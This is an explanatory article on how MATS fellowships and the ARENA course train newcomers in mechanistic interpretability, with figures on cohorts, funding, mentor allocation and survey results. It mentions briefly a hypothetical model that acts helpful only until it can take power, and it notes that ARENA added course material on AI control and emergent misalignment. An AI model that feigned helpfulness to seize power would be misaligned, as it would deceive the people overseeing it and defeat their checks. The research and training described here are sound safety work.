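# Mentorship programmes as a pipeline into interpretability research

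## What mentored interpretability fellowships are and how they began

In a mentored research fellowship, newcomers to a field receive a few months of support and work under an experienced researcher, who helps them choose a problem and meets them regularly to discuss it. From 2022, such fellowships became a common way into research in AI safety, the field concerned with preventing advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. One of their main subjects was mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a neural network's behaviour by finding the computations inside it. The best-known programme, MATS (ML Alignment and Theory Scholars), began in late 2021 with one mentor and had about 40 by the summer of 2024.

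### Activations, features and circuits

A neural network takes in a sentence as numbers. Each layer multiplies and adds them using other numbers, called weights, and the last layer gives the output. The intermediate results are called activations. Because training sets the weights, nobody knows beforehand what procedure they carry out. Neel Nanda, who leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind and has supervised many MATS scholars, describes interpretability research in MATS's *AI Interpretability* as reverse engineering, in which the researcher analyses a trained network's weights to recover the algorithm it has learned. His motive is safety. A helpful model and one that only acts helpful until it can take power may pass all the same behavioural tests, but someone who could read the computation might be able to tell them apart.

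Explanations of this kind start from features, the properties of the input that a network represents. For example, Lucia Quirke, Lovis Heindrich and colleagues, in a paper MATS lists under its summer 2023 cohort, studied a neuron (one of the numbers in a layer) that activates on German text. Neurons in later layers respond to short sequences common in German and predict how they continue, but only while the German neuron is active. Together, these neurons form a circuit, a set of components that carry out an identifiable computation. Jacob Dunefsky, Philippe Chlenski and Nanda, in a paper MATS lists under Winter 2024, define circuit analysis as the search for sparse subgraphs of a model that correspond to specific behaviours. A sparse subgraph leaves out most of the network. Researchers commonly test a proposed circuit by ablation, which means switching off a component and checking whether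 the behaviour disappears.

Most neurons are less obliging than the German one. Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues, also in MATS's summer 2023 list, describe neurons that activate in several unrelated contexts, and they take up a hypothesis about the cause, called superposition: the network represents more features than it has neurons, and gives each feature a direction in the space of activations instead of a neuron of its own. For a layer with n neurons, the activations form a vector **a** of n numbers, and the hypothesis is that

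**a** ≈ f₁**d₁** + f₂**d₂** + … + fₘ**dₘ**, with m larger than n,

where **dᵢ** is the direction for feature i and fᵢ is the strength with which that feature is present.

A small example shows how a network can represent more features than it has neurons. Suppose two neurons represent three features, whose directions have length 1 and lie 120 degrees apart. If only the first feature is present, at strength 1, then measuring **a** along the first direction gives 1. Measuring it along either of the others gives −0.5, which the network can discard by setting negative values to zero. If the first two features are both present at strength 1, each measures only 0.5, half its actual strength. So the packing works as long as features rarely occur at the same time. It also makes the network harder for researchers to interpret, because both neurons respond to more than one feature and neither has a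 plain meaning by itself. Cunningham and colleagues tried to recover the directions with a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few learned features.

### Why beginners could start here

Much of this work needs neither a large model nor a large budget. In *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), which appears in MATS's *Summer 2022*, Bilal Chughtai, Lawrence Chan and Nanda trained small networks to compose the elements of a finite group. Turning a square by 90 degrees and then by 180 is one such composition. Mathematicians understand this task completely, so the researchers had something to compare the weights with. They used representation theory, which turns group elements into matrices, to work out an algorithm that a network could use. They then found that algorithm in the networks' weights and outputs and confirmed it by ablation.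 They also studied whether different networks learn the same circuits. Their algorithm described the whole family of circuits that the networks learned, but which of those circuits a given network learned, and in what order, was arbitrary.

A newcomer can finish a project of that size in a few months, and even a narrow finding counts as a result. Beginners could also work on models larger than toy models. Wes Gurnee, a scholar in the cohort described in MATS's *Winter 2023*, and his colleagues looked for more than 100 features in seven language models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained simple classifiers on the models' activations, which takes far less compute than training a language model.

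The field was also young. Nanda tells applicants in MATS's *AI Interpretability* that it "just doesn't take that long" to learn enough for original work, especially with him to set priorities. On the same page Lee Sharkey, of the safety organisation Apollo Research, says there are plenty of easy problems to work on. Both men were advertising places in their own streams, so their claims deserve some scepticism, but Chughtai and Gurnee lend them some support, since both were scholars and each is the first author of his paper. The more serious reservation about small projects is that an algorithm found in a network trained on one mathematical task may have no counterpart in a large language model. The mixed result on universality gives some reason to worry about this.

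### Why mentors were scarce

A course can teach linear algebra and the coding tools, as ARENA later did. Research judgement is harder to teach this way, such as knowing which question to ask, which assumption to test first, and when to drop a line of work. Feedback on these choices comes late. Someone who picks a bad question alone may find out after two months or never, since interpretability offers many ways to read a pattern into one's own results. Nanda lists scepticism among the skills he selects for because it is easy to trick yourself. A mentor who has watched similar projects fail can often point out a bad question in the first meeting.

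The organisers of MATS published a version of this argument in April 2022, in *SERI ML Alignment Theory Scholars Program 2022*. They believed that working one to one with a mentor was the best and quickest way to learn alignment research, which studies how to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. They also believed that a reading list alone was worse for many people, but they offered no data for either claim. Later surveys support their view only in part. In *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues report that 38% of that winter's scholars named mentorship as the most valuable element of the programme. That is a large share for one element, but most scholars named something else or gave no answer.

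Few people could do the teaching. Rocket and colleagues estimated that the whole of AI safety had roughly 500 technical researchers in the winter of 2023–24, only some of whom worked on interpretability. The 2022 call named six mentors and described mentor time as the "limiting constraint", so the programme would sooner reject a strong applicant than admit a weak one.

### MATS from 2021 to 2024

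MATS began as a programme in alignment theory, not interpretability. The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI), a Stanford University group concerned with threats to humanity's survival, set it up in autumn 2021 with the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger as its only mentor. The organisers understood alignment theory as reasoning from first principles rather than running experiments. Instead of holding an open call, they asked the discussion leaders of an introductory course, AGI Safety Fundamentals, for promising participants. These participants were paid for ten hours of work a week for six weeks, during which they worked through Hubinger's reading list and each rewrote and extended an earlier piece of research he had picked. Hubinger then decided who would go on to two months of research on problems from his own list. The fellowship kept this basic structure, in which participants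 produce a piece of work during a paid trial and a mentor uses it to decide who continues.

Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker, recommended $195,000 for this first round. Its grant for the second round, the first with open applications, was $1,008,127, or about $32,500 for each of the 31 scholars (*Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative SERI MATS Program*). A further grant of $457,380 was for work with Conjecture, an AI company in London (*Conjecture — SERI MATS Program in London*, 2022).

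From then on the programme had three phases. The training phase was remote and mostly reading. In 2022 the plan was four weeks at about ten hours a week, followed by a two-week research sprint with a mentor to test whether the pair worked well together. By the winter of 2023–24 only Nanda's stream (his group of scholars) still had a training phase, and he used it to select scholars. The research phase was full-time work in Berkeley, California, for eight weeks in 2022 and 2023 and ten in the summer of 2024. Scholars in the later cohorts handed in a research plan partway through and presented their findings to an audience of researchers. In the extension phase, some scholars continued their projects for several more months, many of them in London, where MATS's leaders had co-founded a shared research office, the London Initiative for Safe AI, in September 2023. According to MATS, 72% of those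 who applied for an extension in the winter 2023–24 cohort got one.

Scholars received money, housing, an office and, from the winter of 2022–23, help from staff as well as from their mentor. The 2022 call offered $6,000 for completing the training and the sprint, and $16,000 at the end of the programme. In the summer of 2023 the rate was $40 an hour. MATS and AI Safety Support, the organisation that paid the grants, then cut it to $30, or $4,800 a month, after a survey found that former scholars would have come for $2,160 a month on average and that 35% would have come for nothing. Rocket and colleagues note that the survey left out people who never became scholars because the pay was too low. They estimate that the cut allowed the programme to take about 18 more scholars, and they had heard of one person who didn't apply because of it.

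MATS's theory of change, its account of how the programme is supposed to do good, covers both the field and the individual scholar. In 2022 the organisers thought nobody yet knew which approach to alignment would work, so they wanted to back many at once, hoping they would not all fail together. They also thought many able people stayed out of the field because they knew no mentors, had no colleagues to talk to, or could not take the risk. MATS wants each scholar to develop depth, breadth and taste. Depth is command of one specialist area and the technical skill to do new work in it. Breadth is familiarity with the other agendas and with methods from elsewhere. Taste is the judgement described above. In an earlier version, given in the comments on *How MATS addresses mass movement building concerns*, MATS staff listed "epistemology" instead of taste, meaning habits such as starting from a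 specific threat and working back to a task one can do now.

Scholars in the winter of 2023–24 rated their own progress on these dimensions, reporting average gains on a ten-point scale of 1.93 for breadth, 1.53 for depth and 1.35 for taste. Self-ratings are weak evidence, and the differences are small. Still, scholars reported the least progress in taste, where mentors are supposed to matter most. That would be expected if taste takes longer than one winter to acquire, even with help.

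The cohorts grew as follows. A dash means that MATS lists no number of applicants on its page for that cohort.

| Cohort | Scholars | Mentors | Applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, 2021–22 | about 10–15 in the trial | 1 | no open call |
| Summer 2022 | 31 | 7 | — |
| Winter 2022–23 | 58 | 17 | — |
| Summer 2023 | 60 | 15 | 461 |
| Winter 2023–24 | 63 | 20 or 23 | 429 |
| Summer 2024 | about 90 | 40 | — |

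MATS gives two figures for the number of mentors in winter 2023–24. Rocket and colleagues give 20 in their introduction, as does MATS on its cohort page, but they later count 23 and list them by name, 7 returning and 16 new. The list makes 23 the safer count of individuals. Perhaps the lower figure counts some joint mentors as one.

The number of MATS scholars hardly changed between the winter of 2022–23 and the winter of 2023–24. Limited mentor time was one reason, but MATS was also short of money for both 2023 cohorts, and in the second it could not admit as many scholars as its mentors wanted. The number rose substantially in the summer of 2024, when MATS also became an independent nonprofit and took on at least four mentors in AI governance.

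Interpretability, meanwhile, had become central to the programme. Nanda, who was not among the six mentors in the April 2022 call, was on the list for the following winter, when scholars also ran their own interpretability study group. About a fifth of the projects in the summer of 2023 were in mechanistic interpretability, and the next winter 52% of the final presentations featured interpretability research. Interpretability is a broader category than mechanistic interpretability, so the true rise was probably smaller than the difference between these figures.

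By 2026, MATS had about 120 fellows (its newer word for scholars) and 100 mentors per cohort, according to its *How many applicants made it to each stage?* The call *Apply to MATS Summer 2026* announced a 12-week main programme.

### Other full-time fellowships

Other programmes soon ran alongside MATS. Constellation, an AI safety office in Berkeley, ran the Astra Fellowship and a Visiting Researchers Program in the same winter as MATS's 2023–24 cohort, and paid the same $30 an hour. The programmes drew on the same small pool of people. One MATS scholar said they would otherwise have gone to Astra, and some mentors would otherwise have mentored for another programme that winter. LASR Labs, in London, puts participants into small teams, and each team writes a paper under one supervisor over about three months. People who could not leave a job or a degree for that long could join part-time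 and remote schemes such as AI Safety Camp and SPAR.

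## Preparing for research: the ARENA course

ARENA (Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator) is a full-time course in London that teaches the programming and machine learning behind AI safety research, including the standard methods of mechanistic interpretability. Since 2024 each round has lasted four or five weeks and had between 11 and 33 participants. Many more people use the exercises, which ARENA publishes online. *ARENA 2.0*, by O'Rourke and McDougall, reports that 6 of 15 scholars in one of Nanda's early MATS cohorts rated the exercises among their three most helpful resources.

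### Exercises instead of a mentor

Callum McDougall founded ARENA, and its first round had only five full-time participants. The second ran for six weeks in May and June 2023, in the London office that MATS used. Its curriculum drew on two earlier courses: a self-study course in deep learning by the alignment researcher Jacob Hilton, and the Machine Learning for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB) run by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Like MLAB, ARENA relied heavily on exercises, so that participants could use a method and not only describe it.

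A day at ARENA starts with a lecture. Participants then write code in pairs, with help from teaching assistants when they get stuck. The exercises have known answers, so pairs can quickly check their code. Participants work without known answers only in the last week, when they do a short project of their own, called a capstone. Some capstones in 2023 had outside mentors, and several participants kept working on theirs long after the course, but unlike a fellowship, ARENA doesn't provide months of supervision.

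Admission depends on a coding test and an interview. ARENA looks for good Python programmers who are likely to work on safety, because the same skills are useful for making AI more powerful. One reader of the 2023 results commented that ARENA had trained a group of potential capabilities researchers. McDougall replied that the course selected strongly for people who already knew the alignment field, and that the median participant put their chance of a career in technical safety at over 70%. Another commenter, who had taken the course, then wrote that they might well work on capabilities the next year because they had been short of funding for months, a problem that selection can do little to solve.

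ARENA pays for travel and housing but gives no stipend, which keeps its costs low compared with fellowships. A reader of ARENA's account of the autumn 2024 round cited a £245,895 grant for that round, or about £7,450 for each of the 33 participants. Open Philanthropy's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator* (2025) records a further £817,200.

### From a transformer to a circuit

The interpretability chapter begins with building a transformer, the kind of network behind modern language models. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and predicts the next token at each position. Its layers contain attention heads, which carry information from earlier positions to later ones, and blocks called MLPs, which process each position separately. Heads and MLPs add their outputs to a running total at each position, called the residual stream. The model turns the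 final total into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A higher logit means a more probable token.

Participants then learn TransformerLens, an open-source library that stores a model's activations during a run and lets the user change them. In an early exercise, they use it to find induction heads, which are attention heads that continue repeated sequences. If a text has mentioned Ada Lovelace and the word "Ada" comes up again, an induction head attends to the token that followed "Ada" the first time and raises the logit of "Lovelace". A good test is to give the model a string of random tokens twice in a row. The first copy is unpredictable, so if the model predicts the second copy well, it must be using the first.

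The course next covers a full circuit, which researchers at Redwood Research found by studying how GPT-2 Small, an early language model with 12 layers, completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the shops, John gave the bag to". The right answer is Mary, the indirect object, and the task is called indirect object identification (IOI). The circuit has 26 attention heads in seven categories. Roughly, it identifies the names in the sentence, detects which one occurs twice, and predicts the other. *How ARENA course material gets made* describes making teaching material from such a paper by first replicating the result and then turning the replication into exercises. The IOI exercises are meant to show beginners what exploratory work on a transformer looks like.

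### Activation patching in numbers

The main technique in these exercises is activation patching, which copies an activation from one run of the model into another to see whether the output changes. It needs two prompts. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, uses a pair almost identical to this one:

- Clean: "When John and Mary went to the shops, John gave the bag to" (answer: Mary)
- Corrupted: "When John and Mary went to the shops, Mary gave the bag to" (answer: John)

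The researcher also needs a number that measures how far the model prefers one name to the other. If ℓ(t) is the logit of token t, the probability of t is exp(ℓ(t)) divided by the sum of the same expression over all tokens. That sum cancels when one probability is divided by another, so

p(Mary) / p(John) = exp(ℓ(Mary) − ℓ(John)).

The quantity in brackets is the logit difference. It leaves out everything that raises or lowers both names' logits equally, such as whether the next word should be a name rather than "the" or "them".

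In TransformerLens' *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, GPT-2 Small's logit for Mary is 3.337 higher than its logit for John on the clean prompt, so Mary is about 28 times as probable. On the corrupted prompt, John's logit is 3.202 higher, so the Mary-minus-John difference is −3.202.

The researcher now runs the clean prompt and stores its activations. She runs the corrupted prompt too, but at one chosen place she overwrites the activation with the stored clean one and lets the rest of the computation continue as usual. To compare patches, she converts the result to a normalised score:

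score = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted).

Suppose the patched run gives a logit difference of 1.70. The score is then (1.70 + 3.202) / (3.337 + 3.202) = 4.902 / 6.539, or about 0.75, which means the patch restored about three quarters of the difference between the two runs. A score of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and a score of 1 means it fully restored the clean result. At a score of about 0.49, the logit difference is zero, so the two names are equally probable.

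Some scores can be predicted from the set-up alone, so they are a good check on the code. GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so the activations before the changed name are the same in both runs, and patching them gives 0. Patching the residual stream at the changed name before the first layer gives 1, because this turns the corrupted prompt into the clean one. Patching the last position after the final layer also gives 1, because the model makes its prediction from that activation alone. The information about which name occurred twice must therefore move from the changed name to the last position between those two points. The scores for the middle layers show where this happens, and patching individual heads helps to find the heads that move the information.

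Ablation is less precise than activation patching because it removes everything the component does, while a patch changes only what differs between the prompts. *How to think about activation patching* therefore recommends making the prompts as similar as possible, so that most of the circuits involved run the same way in both and the patch does not affect them.

Beginners can still make mistakes with the direction of the patch. *How to use and interpret activation patching*, an earlier version of which went to MATS scholars in July 2023, distinguishes denoising from noising. Denoising puts clean activations into the corrupted run, as above, and tests whether they are enough to restore the answer. Noising puts corrupted activations into the clean run and tests whether the answer depends on the ones they replace. The two can give different results when heads are patched one at a time. If the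 answer requires two heads together, restoring only one doesn't bring it back, so denoising misses both, while corrupting either one spoils the answer. If either head is enough on its own, denoising finds both, but noising misses them because the other head still produces the answer.

The chapter then moves from circuits to features. Participants study superposition in small networks and train sparse autoencoders to recover the features. McDougall finished these exercises before the early 2024 round. *Intro to superposition and sparse autoencoders* mentions conversations with Nanda and others in MATS's interpretability streams as a reason for releasing the exercises separately. Other exercises cover linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on activations, and inference-time intervention, which changes a model's activations as it generates text.

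### What participants reported

ARENA surveys participants at the start and end of each round. The table gives its figures for applications, participants' self-rated skill in interpretability, and their estimates of how long they would have taken to learn the same material on their own. A dash marks a missing figure.

| Round | Applications | Participants | Interpretability skill out of 10, before and after | Self-study estimate, whole course | Self-study estimate, interpretability |
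|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0, May–June 2023 | — | 16 in exit survey | — | — | — |
| 3.0, early 2024 | — | 11 | — | — | — |
| 4.0, Sept–Oct 2024 | about 350 | 33 | — | 10.2 weeks | 3.7 weeks |
| 5.0, April–May 2025 | about 350 | 28 | 3.4 → 6.1 | 9.3 weeks | 3.1 weeks |
| 6.0, Sept–Oct 2025 | about 280 | 27 | 3.7 → 6.1 | 10.8 weeks | 3.5 weeks |
| 7.0, Jan–Feb 2026 | about 370 | 29 | 3.7 → 7.0 | 9.4 weeks | 3.2 weeks |
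| 8.0, May–June 2026 | 571 | 26 | 3.7 → 6.4 | 9.6 weeks | 2.4 weeks |

A few of these numbers are uncertain. ARENA later reported about 330 applications for 5.0, and it gives the final rating for 8.0 as both 6.4 and 6.3. But places clearly became much harder to get, with applications per participant rising from about 11 in the autumn of 2024 to more than 20 in the summer of 2026.

Self-rated skill rose by between 2.4 and 3.3 points in every round that measured it. Ratings for a specific task rose more. In ARENA 8.0, for example, confidence in identifying circuits rose from 4.3 to 7.9. Participants had just practised that task, whereas interpretability as a whole may seem larger the more of it they see. Some participants in the autumn 2025 round told ARENA that they had learned how much they hadn't known, so their first ratings had been too high and the survey understated their progress.

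ARENA followed this up by asking the next two groups how accurate their first ratings had been. In 7.0, about equal numbers thought they had rated themselves too high, too low and correctly. In 8.0, most thought their ratings had been about right, a significant minority thought they had been too low, and two people thought they had been too high. A first rating that is too low exaggerates the gain, so the 8.0 ratings may overstate the gain rather than understate it. In either direction, the error is probably too small to explain a rise of almost three points.

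The ratings are good evidence that people leave ARENA more confident and reasonable evidence that they have learned something, but much weaker evidence of how good they have become. There is no comparison group, and ARENA's evaluation in 2026 still relied mainly on surveys, although O'Rourke and McDougall already wanted measures other than self-report in 2023. Comparing rounds is also risky, because the ratings may partly reflect participants' modesty. The 8.0 group started with lower self-ratings in reinforcement learning and model evaluation than the 7.0 group, even though admission had been more competitive. ARENA's explanation is that it had admitted many doctoral researchers from other fields who were especially aware of what they didn't know.

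The self-study estimates have a different weakness. They suggest that four weeks of teaching save most people five or six weeks, but this assumes that those people would have finished the material alone. One participant in ARENA 8.0 thought the main benefit of the course was not speed but that "it provided the structure and motivation for it to actually happen". Without ARENA, someone like that may never finish the material. The low figure of 2.4 weeks for interpretability in the same round also needs care, because some participants said they and others had covered only about half of the intended material.

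Jobs are easier to count, but most of them had little to do with the course. Four participants in 4.0 had full-time safety jobs lined up by the end, and a reader asked how they had got through hiring so quickly and what would have happened without ARENA. Later rounds suggest that they may have had offers before the course. Eight people in 5.0 had confirmed offers at the end, most of which ARENA says they held before they arrived, and all six people with confirmed offers in 8.0 received them before the course began. Two other participants in 8.0 and one in 7.0 were in hiring processes that ARENA attributes directly to their weeks in its London office. These three are better evidence of the course's effect than the confirmed jobs in 8.0, though they had not yet been hired.

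### A smaller share for interpretability

Transformers and interpretability took up 8 of 24 taught days in 2023 and 5 of 20 by 2026, a fall from a third of the course to a quarter. The reduction was deliberate, as O’Rourke and McDougall had concluded that interpretability took up too much of the course, even though participants rated it highest. They understood why it suited beginners, but thought it was popular with new researchers partly because courses like ARENA had produced so much teaching material for it. They believed ARENA could do the same for other subjects.

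The largest change came in ARENA 4.0, which added a week on evaluations, which test what a model can do and how it behaves. In 2026 ARENA added material on AI control, which aims to keep a model from doing harm even if it is misaligned. It also added a chapter called Alignment Science, whose subjects include emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow task makes it behave badly in general.

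The methods taught in the interpretability week also changed. *New ARENA material* announced exercises on linear probes, activation oracles (language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations) and attribution graphs (which trace how features contribute to a particular output). This turnover is partly deliberate. *How ARENA course material gets made* recommends choosing active research areas, and gives this as one reason for leaving out causal tracing, which was influential but which few people were still working on.

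Interpretability was the most popular part of the course in ARENA 7.0, where 15 of 29 participants chose it as their favourite, and it still came first in 8.0, with 9 of 26. Some participants in 6.0 wanted two weeks of it, but one in 8.0 asked whether ARENA should reduce it further because the industry's priorities were changing.

### On to a fellowship, or straight to research

ARENA participants do go on to fellowships, but it is unclear how many. Some of the five full-time participants in the first round went on to MATS, and several people from the second went to a summer fellowship in Cambridge. ARENA (2025) lists MATS, LASR Labs and Pivotal, another research fellowship, among its alumni's destinations, but gives no numbers. The end-of-course surveys come too early to provide them, since many people apply for their next position only after the course. People also move from fellowships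 to ARENA. Eight participants in 8.0 came from safety work or fellowships, some of whom had just finished another programme. For them, ARENA filled gaps in their training after they had already tried research.

Nanda's advice to people learning on their own, updated in September 2025, would get them to research sooner. He recommends spending at most a month on the basics, then two to four weeks on small projects of one to five days each, and after that working in sprints of one or two weeks. After each sprint, the learner should review what happened and move to another project unless the current one is going very well. He warns academics in particular against reading papers for months before writing any code.

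Nanda still sends beginners to some of ARENA's exercises. He considers it essential to build a transformer and to learn the basic tools and activation patching. For sparse autoencoders, he thinks it is enough to know how to use one, and he tells readers to skim or skip the material before that. This selection makes a month plausible. Participants in rounds 4.0 to 8.0, who had passed ARENA's coding test, thought the fundamentals and interpretability weeks together would have taken them about five or six weeks if they had studied alone. He also suggests using language models as tutors, for instance to set exercises and criticise the learner's explanations.

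His reason for the hurry is that feedback on research judgement is slow. It can take weeks to learn whether dropping a project was the right decision, and months to learn whether one's ideas are good. Exercises train skills with quick feedback, such as debugging an experiment, but more of them wouldn't improve judgement much. By that argument, the most valuable extra week at ARENA would be a second week of capstones. Six of the 26 participants in ARENA 8.0 thought the course was too short, mostly because they wanted time to consolidate what they had learned, and several people suggested longer projects.

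## Choosing mentors and dividing places among them

A newcomer who has learned the basics, at ARENA or alone, still needs a mentor who wants to supervise the kind of research they want to do. In the winter of 2023–24, MATS chose its mentors first and then let each of them pick scholars, so the choice of mentors largely determined what the cohort studied. Rocket and colleagues say the main reason for this order is that mentors are the best judges of who can contribute to their projects. They add that funders give partly according to how much they like the mentors, so the choice of mentors also affects how many scholars MATS can afford.

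### Six questions about each candidate

Anyone who wanted to mentor that winter filled in a form, and MATS's executive team reviewed it with six questions in mind:

- How much would extra work on this person's agenda reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe?
- What do trusted experts think of the person and the agenda?
- How much is there to learn from trying the agenda, and could it start a new paradigm if the field needs one?
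- How much experience does the person have in research and in mentoring?
- What would they do with their time if MATS didn't support them?
- How would supporting them and their scholars shape the ideas and talent in AI safety as a whole?

Nobody can estimate very precisely how much a research agenda reduces the risk of catastrophe, so the opinions of trusted experts may have counted for a lot. MATS had not listed those opinions among its criteria the summer before. It asked what candidate mentors would otherwise do because the programme may add little for someone who already has PhD students or a company's recruiters to draw on. It asked about the wider field because the field is so small that a cohort of about 60 scholars devoted to one style of research could pull the whole field towards that style.

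The answers can conflict. A senior researcher at a large company may have the most experience but need MATS the least, and Rocket and colleagues give no weights for settling such a case. They also point out that mentors can't be judged one by one, because the value of each depends on who else is on the list. A second mentor for sparse autoencoders may add little if both would supervise the same projects, or a great deal if one builds tools that the other's scholars need. To keep the problem manageable, MATS considered only the next cohort and saved no money for later ones, since even the applicants it narrowly rejected were generally talented.

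This left a few people with a lot of discretion, so MATS planned an advisory board of senior figures in AI safety to help it compare agendas and make it answerable to people beyond its own staff. The board would know the field better than any executive team could, but it might favour agendas that senior people already like, which is a risk for a programme that wants to try unproven ones.

But MATS can only choose among people who want to mentor. A reader of the retrospective argued that MATS had too few mentors in AI governance and that its choice of mentors helped explain why so many scholars wanted to work at the largest AI companies. MATS replied that it had been trying to recruit governance mentors since 2022. In the summer of 2023 it approached seven people in governance and strategy, and one was interested. Before the summer of 2024 it approached 25 more and asked them to spread the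 word, which led seven more researchers to express interest. Interpretability had no such shortage, since it was the most popular subject among both potential mentors and applicants.

The list of mentors was also not final when applications opened. *Apply for MATS Winter 2023-24*, the October 2023 call for scholars, names 22 mentors. Rocket and colleagues list 23 after the programme. Buck Shlegeris, Ethan Perez and Owain Evans are missing from the later list, and David Lindner, Jessica Rumbelow, Jérémy Scheurer and Andy Zou are new. This matters to applicants because each mentor sets their own questions, some of which take many hours to answer.

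### The value of the next scholar

MATS was short of money that winter, so it had to ration places. Each mentor stated a maximum, and the executive team divided the places by marginal value, meaning how valuable it thought one more scholar would be to each mentor. If vᵢ(k) is the value of mentor i's k-th scholar, and mentor i already has nᵢ scholars, the next place goes to whichever mentor still below their maximum has the highest vᵢ(nᵢ + 1).

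Suppose, using invented numbers, that an experienced mentor's first eight scholars are worth 10, 9, 8, 7, 5, 4, 3 and 2, and a new mentor's first three are worth 6, 3.5 and 1. If each place goes to the mentor whose next scholar is worth more, the first four go to the experienced mentor and the fifth to the new one. With eight places in all, the experienced mentor gets six scholars and the new mentor two. The experienced mentor's first scholar is worth more than the new mentor's first, and the same holds for the second and third, but the new mentor's first scholar is worth three times as much as the experienced mentor's eighth. Rocket and colleagues say they might give an experienced mentor four places before a less experienced one got any, but might also prefer a new mentor's first scholar to an experienced mentor's eighth.

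The value of each additional scholar falls, perhaps because a mentor's first scholars are usually the strongest applicants and can take the most promising projects, and because they all have to share the mentor's time. Besides doing research, a new mentor's first scholar gives the mentor practice and lets MATS learn whether the agenda produces results and whether the mentor can supervise.

Giving out places in this way produces the highest possible total if the values always fall and don't depend on who else gets a place. By MATS's account of how agendas interact, the values do depend on who else gets a place. A seventh scholar on sparse autoencoders, for example, may be worth less if another mentor has just taken three. The values were also judgements, so the rule is better understood as a way to think about the problem than as a calculation MATS performed.

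Most mentors got fewer scholars than their maximum, some got exactly their maximum, and two got more. Rocket and colleagues expected that with better funding many more mentors would reach their maximum, and that mentors' time, rather than money, would then limit the size of the programme.

### Scholars per mentor

Dividing the number of scholars by the number of mentors gives a first idea of how thinly mentors were spread.

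| Cohort | Scholars | Mentors | Scholars per mentor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2022 | 31 | 7 | 4.4 |
| Winter 2022–23 | 58 | 17 | 3.4 |
| Summer 2023 | 60 | 15 | 4.0 |
| Winter 2023–24 | 63 | 23 | 2.7 |
| Summer 2024 | about 90 | 40 | about 2.3 |

The average number of fellows per mentor roughly halved in two years, and MATS's 2026 figures of about 120 fellows and 100 mentors bring it down to 1.2. This doesn't show that fellows now get more supervision, because several mentors can share one stream.

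Nor does the average describe a typical stream. Nanda had 10 of the 63 scholars in the winter of 2023–24, and he remarked in the comments on the retrospective that the number of scholars is a better guide to where MATS's resources go than the number of mentors. Without him, the average is

(63 − 10) / (23 − 1) = 53 / 22 ≈ 2.4.

Using MATS's other count of 20 mentors, the average for the other mentors is 53 / 19, or about 2.8 scholars each. By either count, Nanda had around four times as many scholars as the average for the rest. The summer before, nine of his trainees went on to the research phase, while the other 14 mentors averaged about 3.6 scholars each.

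The average looks different again from the scholars' side. Suppose each of the 63 scholars had said how many people were in their stream. Ten of them would have answered "ten". Even if the other 53 had been divided as evenly as possible, with three scholars each for nine mentors and two each for thirteen, the average answer would have been

(10 × 10 + 27 × 3 + 26 × 2) / 63 = 233 / 63 ≈ 3.7,

and any less even division makes it higher. So the average scholar was in a larger stream than the average mentor ran, assuming that each scholar had one mentor.

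Nanda's ten scholars worked in pairs, which they formed for the research sprint and kept afterwards, so he had about five projects to supervise. He had also just watched them do a month of training. This makes a late place in his stream less demanding and less risky than it would be elsewhere. Taking ten scholars therefore doesn't contradict the idea that a mentor's eighth scholar is worth less than a new mentor's first.

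### What mentors gave up and what they got

Mentoring takes time away from mentors' own research. In Rocket and colleagues' survey, 95% of mentors said that taking on an additional scholar would have slowed progress on their own projects, and 20% said it would have left less time for their other scholars. Asked about the scholars they already had, 74% of respondents said mentoring took time from the same projects they pursued outside MATS. The other 26% said they would have spent some of that time on projects they couldn't fit in during the programme. At most 23 people answered, so a single mentor's answer changes these figures by at least four percentage points.

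MATS used the 74% to justify its high bar for admission, since mentoring a weak scholar takes time from the mentor's own work. At the median of two hours' contact a week, a ten-week project takes 20 hours of a mentor's time and 400 of a scholar's. Mentoring a good scholar therefore reduces total research only if an hour of the mentor's time is worth more than 20 of the scholar's. This calculation leaves out the time spent on selection and what the scholar learns.

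Mentors most often said that they had helped new researchers, gained experience as mentors, advanced AI safety in general and advanced their own projects. The first two benefits were slightly more common than mentors had expected, but far fewer mentors said MATS had advanced their own projects than had hoped it would. Rocket and colleagues attribute this mainly to first-time mentors expecting more than was possible in ten weeks, which is plausible because 16 of the 23 mentors were new to MATS. Still, many mentors gave up research time for a programme that advanced their own research less than they had hoped.

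Some mentors gained a lot from taking part. One credited an earlier MATS cohort with "the whole line of steering vectors", a method for changing a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its activations. Another said that a project on benchmarks for interpretability would not have happened without the programme. Adrià Garriga-Alonso made progress on ideas he had lacked time for, and Vanessa Kosoy, who works on alignment theory, got a researcher hired to work on her agenda.

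For others, the main gain was practice. Mentors estimated on average that the winter had made them 18% better at mentoring. One thought it had put them three to six months ahead as a mentor, and considered this more important than the research. That mentor planned to take two or three interns that summer instead of one or two. If that is common, the benefit goes largely to people the mentor supervises later, which a survey at the end of the programme can't measure.

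Mentors rated their likelihood of recommending MATS to other researchers at 8.2 out of 10 on average, compared with 9.2 for scholars. So mentors mostly thought their time was well spent, though all of them had volunteered.

### The interpretability mentors

MATS's records for 2022 to 2024 show fairly well who taught interpretability and what they worked on. The records for summer 2022 are sparse, though they include Chughtai's paper with Nanda. The lists of mentors and the papers that MATS files under each cohort give more detail from the next winter onwards. The table shows the cohorts these sources confirm, but some people may have mentored in others too.

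| Mentor | Cohorts | Topics |
|---|---|---|
| Neel Nanda | Winter 2022–23 to Summer 2024 | Neurons and circuits in language models, how models represent sentiment, sparse autoencoders |
| Lee Sharkey | Winter 2022–23 to Summer 2024 | Sparse autoencoders and what makes their features good explanations |
| Alex Turner | Winter 2022–23 to Winter 2023–24 | Steering vectors, goals inside a maze-solving network |
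| Evan Hubinger | Pilot, Winter 2022–23 to Winter 2023–24 | Mainly alignment theory and evaluations, also steering |
| Dan Hendrycks | Winter 2022–23 and Summer 2023 | Representation engineering, among other subjects |
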